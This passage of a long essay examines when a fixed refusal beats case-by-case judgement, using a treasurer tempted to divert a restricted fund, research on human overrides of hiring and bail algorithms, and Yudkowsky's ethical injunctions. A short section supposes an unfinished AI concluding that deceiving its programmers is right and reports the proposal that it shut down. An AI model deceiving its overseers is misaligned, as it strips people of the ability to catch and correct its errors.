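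This assumes that the loss stays the same. If larger diversions do proportionately more damage, so that a chance of saving 1,000 lives carries a risk of losing 4,000, the tolerance limit is still 76 and the refusal is as well supported as before. The treasurer's fund is also limited. If it could not save more than 100 people, she would never meet a real case above the break-even point, and any estimate that put her there would be mistaken.

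But she may have no such ceiling, and the loss may not grow with the gain. An absolute refusal can then be defended only if her reliability falls as the claimed gain rises. To work out how far it must fall, we can use the odds that her verdict is right. At the original stakes, these are 45 to 190, or about 0.24. Diverting does better than refusing if these odds, multiplied by the gain, exceed the 40 lives at risk. At a gain of 10 the product is about 2.4, so refusing is clearly better.

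If a claim ten times as large always has a tenth of the odds of being right, the product stays at 2.4 however large the claim. When she believes she can save 1,000 people, she is right only about once in 420 times, and refusing is still better. If the odds fall more slowly than that, the product keeps growing and eventually passes 40. For example, if a claim has to be a hundred times larger before the odds fall to a tenth, refusing remains better up to a claimed gain of about 2,850 lives, which is much higher than the limit with constant error rates. So refusing is better at every stake only if, in the long run, the odds fall at least as fast as the claimed gain rises.

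The odds might well fall that fast. Opportunities to save 1,000 people by moving one charity's money must be far rarer than opportunities to save ten, but a misplaced decimal point can produce either figure. Large gains may also arise mainly in confused situations, such as the first weeks of an epidemic. Heiner thought that people respond less reliably as their environment becomes more volatile, and Langlois concludes that they may then do better by giving up options they can't trust themselves to use. But someone with 1,000 lives at stake will probably check her figures more carefully than someone with ten. Heiner's theory doesn't specify how fast these effects change the odds.

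### Why the best-looking estimates are too high

The optimizer's curse, which James Smith and Robert Winkler named in 2006, is a well-understood reason to be more suspicious of an estimate because it is attractive. People who estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate tend to overestimate its value, even if they have no bias towards any of the options.

Suppose the treasurer considers three programmes, each of which would save as many lives as the purpose the donors chose. Each of her estimates is equally likely to be 10 lives too high or 10 lives too low, so each is correct on average. She picks the programme with the highest estimate. That estimate will be 10 lives too high unless all three are too low, which has a one in eight chance. On average, she will therefore expect the programme she picks to save 7.5 more lives than the donors' purpose, although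 it would save the same number.

If errors follow a bell curve, the one that looks best of three equally good options seems better than it is by 0.85 of a standard deviation on average. With thirty options, the gap is about two standard deviations, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. If the treasurer noticed a plan because it seemed better than all the others she had seen, she has compared many plans, even if she thinks she has examined only one.

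The exaggeration shrinks when one option is truly much better than the others. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for three options whose true values are equally spaced. When the steps between them are one standard deviation of the estimation error, the chooser finds the best option 73% of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations. When the steps are three standard deviations, she finds it 98% of the time and the disappointment almost disappears. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a mistake in the simulation.

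An inflated estimate does not always lead to a bad choice. The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that someone who picks the option with the highest estimate may be choosing well and only expecting too much from the result. If the treasurer had to give the money to one of three programmes, and knew equally little about each, she should still pick the one that looked best. But her actual choice is between the best-looking programme and leaving the fund alone. The exaggeration affects her estimate of the first much more than her estimate of the second, so it can change what she ought to do.

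The curse can also mislead her when she knows some options better than others. A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes ten boxes of coins, each labelled with an estimate of its contents. One label, 50, is reliable. The other nine are very unreliable, and the highest of them is 60. Those nine boxes each hold 45 coins, so anyone who picks the box labelled 60 gets fewer coins than someone who picks the box with the reliable label.

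In *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), the blogger titotal simulated a similar choice between charities. Fifteen had fairly well-evidenced estimates, and fifteen had estimates with errors four times as large. The two groups were equally good on average. Someone who chose the highest estimate picked a poorly evidenced charity 93% of the time, which was usually the wrong choice. Ignoring the poorly evidenced group saved nearly twice as many lives. The treasurer may be in much the same position if the donors' programme has years of results and the one she admires has a promising pilot study.

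### Why the curse does not justify refusing at every stake

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards what one would have expected before making it. In titotal's example, the charities' true effects have a standard deviation of 100 lives around zero, and the errors have one of 50. The correction then multiplies every estimate by

1 / (1 + (50/100)²) = 0.8

so that a charity that seems to save 250 lives should count as saving 200. If the errors have a standard deviation of 200, the multiplier falls to 0.2 and the same estimate shrinks to 50.

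Suppose that, even when the treasurer is right to divert, the fund saves only a fifth of the lives she expects, whatever the size of her estimate. A claim of 1,000 lives then shrinks to 200 and a claim of 10,000 to 2,000, so the larger claim is still ten times as good. Her break-even point rises from a claimed 169 lives to about 844. Refusing is then sensible in many more cases, but a large enough claim would still favour diverting.

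The result could be different if errors do not follow a bell curve. Very large errors are extremely rare under a bell curve, but a misplaced decimal point or a fraudulent report may make them much more common. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* examines selecting options by a measure equal to true value plus an independent error. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme ones are relatively common, and equally extreme true values are rarer by a large enough margin, then selecting ever higher scores eventually yields options that are no better on average than options chosen at random. If extreme errors are rare enough, selecting higher scores continues to yield better options on average.

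The margin has to grow faster than the score. Roughly, when the score becomes ten times larger, a true value of that size has to become more than ten times rarer relative to an error of that size. This is close to the condition on the treasurer's odds, and when it holds, an enormous claim is nearly worthless as evidence. She should then judge the diversion much as she would one chosen at random, which on her original figures loses 37.5 lives on average, so she should refuse. A moderate claim might still be good evidence, because in this model the expected value can rise with the score at first and fall only when the score becomes extreme.

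So the case for refusing at every stake depends on how common very large errors are compared with very large opportunities. Nobody has that information about secretly diverted charity funds. titotal notes that even charity evaluators see estimated effects and hardly ever the true ones, so they have trouble measuring how far off their estimates usually are. They sometimes apply a rough discount instead. GiveWell, which recommends cost-effective charities, multiplies the measured benefit of deworming by 0.13, because the evidence that it raises incomes comes almost entirely from follow-ups to one experiment. Even a discount this severe is a fixed proportion, so a large enough claimed benefit would survive it.

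The assumption that errors are independent of true value is doubtful too. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* acknowledges that more ambitious plans probably have larger effects and are harder to evaluate. If errors depend on true value, the options that score highest can be worse than options chosen at random, even if the evaluator has no overall bias. That would help the case for refusal, but the dependence can also weaken it, because some very good plans are unusually easy to check.

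### What the calculation leaves out

Heiner's condition uses averages, so it doesn't account for whether mistakes happen together. If 1,000 treasurers make their mistakes independently, the 190 bad diversions will be spread over many years and many charities. If they all believe the same mistaken report, the diversions may come at once. The average loss is the same if each bad diversion still loses 40 lives, but that number probably would not stay at 40. Donors might forgive an occasional scandal but stop making restricted gifts after a hundred in one year.

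Correlation also affects how much the treasurer can learn by asking other people. Suppose she diverts only when three people agree, each judging independently and with the same error rates as hers. They will all approve 72.9% of justified diversions and only 0.8% of unjustified ones, a ratio of about 91, which is above the limit of 76. But if a misleading document fools all three in just one unjustified case out of twenty, the ratio falls below 15. Three colleagues who have read the same report may therefore protect her much less than three independent ones. Shared errors can be harmless in the case of the optimizer's curse, because if the treasurer overestimates every programme by the same amount, she still ranks them correctly.

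The condition also treats r and w as fixed, although people can learn. Araki reports Heiner's view that people get better at handling one kind of information through repeated contact with it, and that the improvement fades as they move away from what they know. A treasurer who always refuses gets no practice with diversions and never sees how one would have turned out. But on the figures above, learning by doing would lose an average of 715 lives over her first 100 cases. Even if she then became infallible, she would gain only half a life per case, because justified diversions are so rare, and she would need another 1,430 cases to make up the loss.

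She could also investigate before acting. *Uncertainty, Flexibility, and the Origin of Predictable Behavior* (Langlois and Miceli, 1991) shows that the choice between acting on a best guess and spending resources to learn the facts has the same structure as the choice between a specialised action and a safe general one. Suppose the treasurer could order an infallible investigation whenever she was about to divert the fund. In 1,000 cases, she would order 235 investigations and save 450 more lives than by refusing. That is slightly less than two lives per investigation, because most would only show that she should leave the fund alone.

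The harm done by refusing is easier to overlook. Heiner's condition includes it only if the agent measures g and l against what will really happen when she refuses. The treasurer has assumed that the fund will do its usual good if she leaves it alone. Suppose the donors' programme has begun to use an unsafe medicine, and leaving the money there will lead to 30 more deaths than she expected. A justified diversion now saves 40 lives instead of 10, and an unjustified one loses 10 instead of 40. Her ratio stays at 4.5 because her judgement is no better than before, but her tolerance limit falls from 76 to 4.75. Refusing is still slightly better, but with 31 extra deaths instead of 30 she would do better to judge each case for herself.

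## Evidence on how well people judge exceptions

The treasurer made up the figures she used when she assumed that she would recognise 90% of justified diversions and wrongly approve 20% of the others. To replace them, she would need a record of people who broke a rule because they thought their case was special, and a way to tell what would have happened if they had followed the rule. Researchers have records like this for hiring, bail and the supervision of offenders, where a person may overrule the recommendation of a test or formula.

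### Managers and judges who overrule a recommendation

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test, an online questionnaire, rated applicants green (most promising), yellow or red, but managers could still hire anyone they liked. The firms mainly wanted people who would stay. The typical worker spent the first several weeks in paid training and left after 99 days. Once a firm had the test, its new workers stayed about 25% longer.

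The researchers counted an exception when a manager hired a yellow applicant and left a green one without a job, or hired a red one ahead of a yellow or green. Their data covered 445 managers and about 91,000 hires made after the test was introduced. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made. If they made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, the managers who made more of them should have hired better workers. Instead, among managers at the same location with similar applicants, those whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed for about 6% less time. At the firms that measured output per hour, there was no sign that exceptions brought in more productive workers.

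A manager who makes more exceptions probably makes more good ones and more bad ones, which raises both r and w in the reliability condition. The shorter stays suggest that the extra bad exceptions did more harm than the extra good ones did good. Hoffman and colleagues also examined exceptions more directly, using applicants whom a manager had passed over but who got a job at the same place in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the red applicants whom managers had hired first, and passed-over yellows stayed about 12% longer. Greens passed over for yellows stayed only 4% longer than those yellows, and that estimate is imprecise.

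The data did not include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases where the better-scoring applicant turned the job down. The result held when the researchers looked only at months with at least as many green applicants as jobs, which makes this explanation less likely. They accept that some managers may have valuable private information, and that a manager's impressions could be more useful in complicated jobs.

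Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that some people do have such information. They studied 62 bail judges in a large American city, who decided which defendants to release before trial. By law, the judges could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or commit a new crime. An algorithm scored this risk and recommended release or detention. The judges overruled it in 18% of 37,855 cases, including more than half of those where it recommended detention.

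A judge may overrule the algorithm because she prefers to release more people, without misjudging anyone's risk. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she released 80% of defendants, they estimated how many of the 80% with the lowest risk scores would have got into trouble if released. Nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if free, just as the treasurer doesn't know what would have happened if she had made a diversion she refused. But the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random, and some judges released nearly everyone, so the researchers could use those judges' results to estimate how the defendants other judges detained would have behaved.

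An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm would have done, and the remaining 10% did better. An estimated 69% of all judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, though this figure has a wide margin of error. On average, the judges' discretion raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points.

These results also allow a rough estimate of a reliability ratio, if we treat "release everyone" as the fixed rule and detention as the exception. The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those got into trouble. The researchers estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would have got into trouble if the judges had released everybody. So out of 1,000 defendants, 147 would have got into trouble if free, but 132 of them were among the 830 whom the judges released. The judges detained only the other 15, or about 10%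 of the 147, and 155 of the 853 who would have caused no trouble, or about 18%.

r/w = 0.10/0.18, or about 0.56

Detaining people at random would give a ratio of 1, and the treasurer put her own ratio at 4.5. The detention estimate is sensitive to the 14.7% figure. At 16.7%, the top of that figure's usual margin of error, the ratio would be about 1.3.

She may hope that she is like the best 10% of judges. Their success was not just luck, because a judge's performance in the first half of her cases predicted her performance in the second half fairly well. But Angelova and colleagues found no significant link between performance and years of experience, a law degree, political affiliation or how often a judge overruled the algorithm. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug problems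 and finances, and the worse ones to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also overreacted to vivid events. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they detained more low-risk defendants, with no detectable improvement in results.

The researchers generally could not measure an individual judge's performance reliably, even with an average of about 600 cases per judge, and the treasurer has only one case.

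### Other experts

Psychologists have also compared expert judgement with formulas in many fields besides bail and hiring. They call it "clinical" prediction when a person weighs the information and "mechanical" prediction when a fixed procedure does. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found that mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, mechanical prediction was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and clinical prediction was substantially better in 6% to 16%. In many studies the two were about equally accurate.

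This kind of accuracy mixes r and w, and the experts in these studies were making whole predictions, whereas the treasurer needs to know about departures from a rule. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen and colleagues, 2024) has the same limitation. It combined 31 studies containing 45,673 judgements about offenders and found that the tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending better than people did without them.

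*A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025) is closer to her problem. It covers 21 studies of eight tools that rate offenders' risk and let an assessor override the rating. Accuracy is usually measured as the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffends has a higher risk rating than one who does not, so guessing gives 0.5. Among offenders whose ratings were changed, the assessors' changes lowered accuracy from 0.674 to 0.593, which is still better than guessing.

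This accuracy score can be converted into a reliability ratio if we assume that the ratings of people who reoffend and people who do not follow bell curves of the same width. An assessor who wrongly flags 20% of the people who do not reoffend will then correctly flag about 31% of those who do, a ratio of roughly 1.5. The original ratings would give a ratio of 2.1. The treasurer's invented error rates correspond to an accuracy score of about 0.93, which would make her a far better judge than these professionals.

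Large single studies have found similar results. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* (2021) used the records of 40,539 people in Ontario and generally found that risk levels predicted less well after professionals had adjusted them. *Risk Assessment Overrides*, by Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, found no improvement from overrides by American federal supervision officers. Many of these overrides make the decision harsher, though. The Government of Canada's *Exploring inconsistencies between actuarial measures and final decisions* describes final decisions that depart from the scores as both less predictive and more conservative. The assessors may be protecting themselves from blame if someone they rated as safe commits a crime. The treasurer, by contrast, is tempted towards the act that would get her into trouble if anyone found out.

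The results from medicine are more mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite research showing that most departures from the guidelines for treating atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, were not justified by measurable differences between patients. But they also cite a study that found doctors and their close relatives are less likely than other patients to follow medication guidelines, perhaps because they know more.

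*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments comparing people, AI systems and the two working together. On average, the combinations did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. According to MIT Sloan, where Malone works, combinations are more promising for tasks at which people already outperform AI. An option to override a rule may therefore be most useful to people whose judgement was already better than the rule.

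### Judging in one's own favour

Most of these professionals had no obvious personal stake in the case at hand. Moore expected people who ask about exceptions to want a particular answer, and bargaining experiments show how easily that desire can affect judgement.

Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein review a series of experiments in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997). Participants read the papers from a real lawsuit in which a motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000, then negotiated a settlement in pairs, one playing each side. Before negotiating, they privately guessed what a judge had awarded, and could earn a bonus for accuracy. Those playing the motorcyclist guessed about $14,500 more than those playing the driver. Their views of a fair settlement differed by about $17,700. The experimenters had assigned the roles at random and given both sides the same papers, so the roles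 must have caused these differences.

In another experiment, some pairs of participants learned which side they were on only after reading the papers. Of these pairs, 6% failed to settle, compared with 28% of pairs who had known from the start. This suggests that people take in evidence differently once they know which conclusion they want. The same may be true of the treasurer, who already admired the other programme when she began to collect her figures.

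A bias like this affects both r and w. Suppose it makes every diversion look half a standard deviation better to her, and that the apparent merits of justified and unjustified cases follow bell curves of the same width. She will then approve 96% of justified diversions instead of 90%, and 37% of unjustified ones instead of 20%, so her reliability ratio will fall from 4.5 to 2.6. The half a standard deviation is only an illustration, since the experiments measured a gap in dollars between two sides of one lawsuit.

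When the experimenters explained the bias to the negotiators beforehand, the negotiators' guesses stayed as far apart as before. Having them list the weaknesses of their own side's case, however, reduced the share of failed negotiations from 35% to 4%. General self-distrust may therefore do little for the treasurer's accuracy unless it leads her to look for specific possible flaws in her plan.

People can also avoid learning how their choices affect others. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007), participants chose either $6 for themselves and $1 for a stranger, or $5 each. About three-quarters chose the equal split. In a second version, participants still chose between $6 and $5 for themselves, but did not know which choice was better for the stranger. They could find out for free by clicking a button, but nearly half did not. When the $6 option did leave the stranger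 with $1, fewer than four in ten chose the equal split.

Larson and Capra repeated the experiment in 2009 with similar results. Grossman (2014) found that far fewer people stayed ignorant if they had to choose ignorance actively, so some of the original participants may have just kept the default. Vu and colleagues combined many later experiments in *Ignorance by Choice* (2023). About 40% of participants avoided information about how their choice would affect someone else, and having the chance to avoid it made generous choices about 16 percentage points less common.

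This is another way for w in the reliability condition to rise. The treasurer might judge the evidence on her desk fairly and still approve a bad diversion because she never rang the people who run the donors' programme. Unlike her, though, all these participants stood to gain money. The experiments make it plausible that wanting a conclusion for other reasons would have a similar effect, but they don't show how large it would be.

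### Learning which method to trust

If people saw how their exceptions turned out, they might learn when to stop making them. In *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025) tested this in four experiments with 2,328 participants. Each participant faced 13 realistic dilemmas, such as whether to buy stolen financial records to convict tax evaders. One option followed a moral rule and the other looked better on a simple weighing of costs and benefits. After each choice, participants read about its outcome. For half of them, the cost-benefit option always turned out well and the rule option badly, and for the other half it was the reverse.

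In the first experiment, the share of participants relying on cost-benefit reasoning rose from 52% at the first dilemma to 68% at the last when such reasoning succeeded, and fell from 56% to 44% when rules succeeded. Some participants applied what they had learned to real donations, and in the fourth experiment they did so about two hours later, in what looked like an unrelated study. These participants had drawn a general conclusion about rules or calculation. Others seemed to have learned only whether it was better to act or to do nothing.

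These experiments measure how quickly people change their minds about p when they see results. They do not measure how well people recognise exceptions, because the experimenters made breaking the rule always right in one condition and never right in the other, so p was either 1 or 0. Maier and colleagues say that they do not know whether rules or cost-benefit reasoning leads to better outcomes in real life, and that there is probably no general answer.

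Participants learned to trust calculation more easily than they learned to trust rules. According to the statistical models that best fitted their choices, 85% to 93% learned a general lesson when calculation succeeded, but only 28% to 42% did when rules succeeded. The researchers suggest this is because calculation is a single method, whereas the relevant rule changed from one dilemma to the next. They have not yet tested whether people would learn faster with one constant rule, like the treasurer's. If the difference also exists outside the laboratory, people could learn to trust their calculations after a few lucky exceptions faster than they would learn to trust rules after a few disasters.

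The feedback in these experiments was also immediate, complete and correct, and the treasurer is unlikely to get feedback that good. In the 2026 UC Irvine talk *Learning How to Make Moral Decisions*, Lieder presented evidence that what people learn depends on which results they attend to. A treasurer who visits the programme she helped, and never the one she took the money from, may learn the wrong lesson from a bad diversion. In the experiments behind *Moral decision-making ‘on the fly’*, participants learned even arbitrary moral rules from feedback within 30 trials and kept applying them after the feedback stopped.

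People may already be more cautious when they are unsure of the results. Kortenkamp and Moore (2014), in *Ethics Under Uncertainty*, asked 140 students about dilemmas in which killing one person would save many. The students rated the killing as less appropriate and less moral when its consequences were uncertain. A second experiment showed that lower expected values and a wish to avoid the worst case could not fully explain this. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, suggests that such results may arise because people rely more on rules, discount uncertain benefits, or worry more about losses.

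Greater caution would reduce both r and w, and it improves the ratio only if people become more cautious about bad exceptions than about good ones. Kortenkamp and Moore did not test whether they do. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, a paper on aligning AI with human values, cite the experiment to support the view that relying on utilitarian calculation becomes less appropriate as uncertainty grows. But the experiment shows what students thought was appropriate, and they could have been wrong.

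### From hiring and bail to moral rules

Nobody seems to have measured directly how often people correctly identify justified exceptions to moral rules. Researchers would need to know which exceptions were justified, including those people decided against. They would also need an agreed measure of a good result, which bail decisions have only because judges are required by law to consider a single kind of risk.

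Moral psychologists usually study when people find it acceptable to break a rule, rather than how well people judge exceptions. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022), for example, proposes that people consider both whether breaking the rule would lead to a better outcome and whether the person the rule protects would agree to it. The treasurer has thought a good deal about the outcome but has not asked the donors. Even if most people would approve of her exception, it might still lead to 40 deaths.

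So she has to rely on evidence from other fields. Like her, hiring managers and bail judges know things about a case that the rule does not take into account, and they think this is enough to overrule it. Most of them were wrong, even though they were experienced and made such decisions all the time. A treasurer might consider diverting a restricted fund once in her career, so it would be surprising if she were much better at judging exceptions than they were.

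The comparison may still be unfair to her. The managers and judges were compared with statistical tools built from past cases to predict the outcome in question. The rule against diverting restricted funds gives the same answer every time, and a person who does worse than a good formula may still do better than a blunt rule. The rough calculation from the bail data is a closer comparison, because "release everyone" is just as blunt, and the judges' exceptions to it seem to have been little better than chance, or worse, though this covers only one kind of decision in one city.

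The evidence is much less useful for estimating the other quantities. Bail records show how many defendants get into trouble, but no comparable record shows how many tempting diversions are justified, so p is still a guess. The studies count new arrests and months in a job, which are unrelated to how many lives a diversion saves or how donors would react to it. The bargaining experiments show the direction in which personal interest biases people, but they cannot give a value for w.

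If the treasurer used the ratio of 1.5 from the overridden risk ratings instead of her 4.5, and kept her original stakes, always refusing would do better unless more than about 73% of the diversions that treasurers consider were justified. With 4.5, the threshold was 47%.

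## Choosing which acts to refuse and what could override the refusal

The treasurer has good reason to doubt her verdict on the restricted fund, but she could also be wrong about whom to hire or which bank to use. She can't refuse everything she might be wrong about, so she has to pick the acts that deserve a fixed refusal. For each one she also has to set an override threshold, which is how strong the case for breaking the rule must be before she may act on it.

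### Two grounds for an ethical injunction

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, uses "ethical injunction" to mean a rule against doing something even when it is the right thing to do. In *Ethical Injunctions*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, he explains why this only seems contradictory. The agent refrains when her brain has computed that the act is right, and from the inside she cannot tell this apart from the act actually being right. He thinks two kinds of situation can support such a rule.

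In the first, a known bias makes people too ready to reach conclusions that serve them. Yudkowsky calls this running on "corrupted hardware". In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, an essay on the same website, he suggests that people may have evolved to start revolutions sincerely believing they are better than their rulers, and then to become corrupt once they have power. A would-be ruler feels righteous whether or not he would govern well, so the feeling is poor evidence that he would. Yudkowsky's rule is that, for the good of the tribe, nobody should cheat to seize power even when this would benefit the tribe. He avoids writing "even when it seems to benefit the tribe" because people would reply that in their case it really would.

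The philosopher Derek Parfit noted that someone who wants another person dead can easily come to believe that the death would be for the best. He concluded that it would be better if people were strongly disposed not to kill, even when they believe that killing would improve the outcome. Rocchè (2026) discusses this argument in *The Authority of Law and Indirect Theories of Decision-Making*.

Yudkowsky offers his evolutionary story as a conjecture, and it fits the treasurer only loosely because she wants neither power nor money. The bargaining experiments, in which people came to favour a side assigned to them at random, give her a better reason to worry.

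The second kind of situation is one where an act sometimes goes disastrously wrong for reasons that the agent's model leaves out. Yudkowsky calls such acts "black swan bets", and his main example is self-deception. A comforting false belief may do no harm for years, but if the believer then finds a lump and prays instead of seeing a doctor, that one failure can cancel all the good the belief did.

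Suppose that 199 out of 200 unjustified diversions each result in 40 lives lost, as the treasurer assumes, but the remaining one starts a scandal that ruins several charities and results in 10,000 lives lost. The average loss is then about 90 lives. Someone who had watched 50 unjustified diversions would have a 78% chance of never having seen the scandal, and would probably keep using the figure of 40.

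A hidden disaster raises l, the loss in the reliability condition, so even a perfectly fair-minded treasurer would have to worry about it. The studies of managers and judges don't help her here, because they measured how well people judge ordinary cases, not how badly a rare case can end.

### Where the grounds give out

An absolute injunction would hold whatever the evidence. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether he can endorse one for every possible state of a human brain, because "the universe isn't kind enough for me to trust that". He is most confident about the rule against self-deception. He accepts that many people have been better off with a false belief, but he knows of nobody who could tell beforehand that they would be, just as nobody can knowingly buy the winning lottery ticket.

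Yudkowsky also discusses the thought experiment in which pushing one innocent person in front of a train is certain to save five. He suggests that a human could reply that nobody with human biases can ever be that certain, but then calls this reply a dodge, since circumstances can force people into such situations.

The first ground holds only for agents who have the bias. Yudkowsky would not extend "the end doesn't justify the means" to a society of AIs whose estimates are well calibrated, so that things they consider 90% likely happen about 90% of the time. In his view, the tendency of power to corrupt is a specific biological adaptation that a well-designed AI wouldn't develop by itself. He would not assume such an AI was malfunctioning if it pushed one person onto the tracks to save five, after considering the effect on humans who heard of it. He is describing an ideal, and other AIs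 might have biases of their own. He wants a very strict rule for an AI that is still being built. If it ever decides that deceiving its programmers is right, it should shut down without reconsidering, because it is more likely that its goals are faulty than that the deception is right.

Agents with the opposite bias would need the opposite rule. Yudkowsky imagines minds that overestimate how much they harm others when they act to benefit themselves. Without a rule that "the ends do not prohibit the means", they would refuse to breathe for fear of using someone else's oxygen. To be cautious, they would sometimes have to benefit themselves at other people's expense.

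The treasurer therefore has to know whether she leans towards lenience or strictness. Yudkowsky reports that the people he meets who want to modify their ethics always want to make them more lenient. This is weak evidence about people in general, because someone who has decided to be stricter has no reason to ask for his approval. A treasurer who dreads the auditors might lean towards leaving money where it is, even when it does no good there.

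### Five questions about an act

Yudkowsky gives no checklist, but his two grounds and the reliability condition suggest five questions to ask about a kind of act:

- Are justified exceptions rare?
- Will the agent feel a strong temptation to find one?
- Would the harm from a mistake be hard to undo?
- Is she unlikely to learn how her exceptions turned out?
- Can she describe the act clearly enough to recognise it without using the judgement she distrusts?

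The more of these questions she answers yes, the stronger the case for a fixed refusal. Rarity and temptation affect how many of her exceptions will be mistakes. If she can easily undo a mistake, she can experiment, and with good feedback she could improve until she no longer needed the rule. Poor feedback also lets the disasters described under the second ground go unnoticed.

The rule's wording affects how much the treasurer has to interpret. "Never use money irresponsibly" is useless to her, because she thinks the diversion is responsible. "Never spend a restricted fund on anything but its stated purpose without the donors' written consent" leaves her much less to interpret. But a rule this specific can forbid harmless acts and permit harmful ones, which Rocchè illustrates with an example from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer. After a dog annoys customers, a restaurant owner bans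 dogs. The ban keeps out dogs that would have bothered nobody but allows a pet bear. Similarly, the treasurer's rule would stop her from sending blankets to the villagers they were meant for if a flood had forced those villagers out of the district the donors named, but it would not stop her from charging the fund an inflated share of the office rent.

| Question | Secretly diverting a restricted fund | Lying in general | Lying to the people who check one's work |
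|---|---|---|---|
| Rare exceptions? | Probably, though nobody has counted | No | Probably |
| Strong temptation? | Yes, for someone who admires another programme | Often | Yes, for anyone with something to hide |
| Hard to undo? | Yes, if people die or donors leave | Sometimes | Often, because nobody else can step in |
| Poor feedback? | Yes | Mixed | Yes |
| Clear description? | Yes | Fairly clear | Yes |

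Lying in general fails at the first question because people often have good reasons to lie. They tell harmless lies to keep a birthday party secret, and a family hiding refugees has an excellent reason to lie to the police. Yudkowsky points out that lies have drawbacks people tend to forget, since a liar has to protect each lie against every truth and method of inquiry that might expose it. That is a reason to lie less often than seems worthwhile, but it doesn't make justified lies rare.

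It works much better to refuse a narrower class of acts, those that keep others from catching the treasurer's mistakes. If she lies to her auditor, the person most likely to notice a mistake can no longer do so, and any error in her reasoning will go uncorrected. The same reasoning supports Yudkowsky's shutdown rule for an unfinished AI. A secret diversion of funds would also nearly always break two rules, because she would have to falsify the accounts to hide it.

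Yudkowsky warns people against waiting until they are really tempted and then trying to work out whether they are wiser than their ethics on that occasion. The treasurer is already tempted, so she should be suspicious of her own answers to the five questions. She can reduce the problem by answering them for treasurers in general, or by putting them to a colleague who has never heard of her favourite programme.

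### Haukelid and the ferry

As an example of an injunction, Yudkowsky proposes that nobody should ever murder an innocent person who has helped them, because anyone who thinks this is right is far more likely to be mistaken. He then tests the rule against an event from February 1944, when a Norwegian ferry, the *Hydro*, was about to carry heavy water across Lake Tinn on its way to Germany. The Allies feared that Germany would use it to make an atomic bomb. Knut Haukelid and other members of the resistance slipped on board to plant explosives, and a watchman discovered them. In Yudkowsky's account, which follows a history by Richard Rhodes, Haukelid said that they were hiding from the Gestapo, and the watchman let them stay. Haukelid thought of warning him but decided that this might endanger the mission, so he thanked the man and shook his hand. The ferry sank the next day. Yudkowsky hopes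 never to face such a choice, but he "can't say a word against" Haukelid's decision.

Another of the saboteurs, Knut Lier-Hansen, remembered the night a little differently in PBS's *Hitler's Sunken Secret* (2005). He said he had lied to the guard himself and had wondered whether he would have to kill him. The guard went off duty at six in the morning, and the man on the next shift went down with the ferry. If Lier-Hansen was right, the guard who helped them survived, but their silence still left others on board to die. The sinking killed 14 Norwegians and four German soldiers, according to *The Race for Norwegian Heavy Water, 1940-1945* (Njølstad, Grimnes and colleagues, 1995).

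The first ground for an injunction applies poorly here, because Haukelid seems to have been looking for a reason not to act. According to PBS's notes on the telegrams, he told London three days before the transfer that Kjell Nielsen, an engineer at the plant, thought the useful heavy water was not worth the German reprisals that would follow. London replied the same evening that the Allied command considered the probable Norwegian deaths regrettable but necessary.

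The second ground applies much better. One of the saboteurs had tried to time the explosion for the point where rescue would be easiest, but the ferry left late, according to *The Heroes of Telemark*, a history by Norsk Hydro, the company that made the heavy water. A far larger gap in the Allies' knowledge was that Germany had given up trying to build a bomb by the autumn of 1942, before any of the Allied operations against the plant, as Grimnes explains in his chapter for Njølstad and colleagues. The ferry carried about half a ton of heavy water, and PBS's historian estimates that one working reactor needed about five tons. Grimnes thinks the operations probably hindered a more modest German project to build a reactor for energy, so the sinking may not have been entirely pointless.

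Haukelid had to choose without knowing what we know in hindsight, that a fixed refusal would have saved 18 lives with very little loss. Suppose he had reasonably estimated a 1% chance that sinking the shipment would prevent a bomb that would have killed 100,000 people. The expected gain was then 1,000 lives. On those figures, even keeping silent towards one friendly watchman was justified if warning him would have raised the mission's chance of failure by more than about 0.1 percentage points. The rule against letting a helper die is clearly defined and would prevent irreversible harm, but in a war against an enemy who might be building such a weapon, justified exceptions may be too common for the rule to hold without any override.

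Haukelid also asked people in London who were better placed to know, as an agent who distrusts himself should. This didn't help, because they were wrong about the same thing he was unsure of.

### When several people could each act alone

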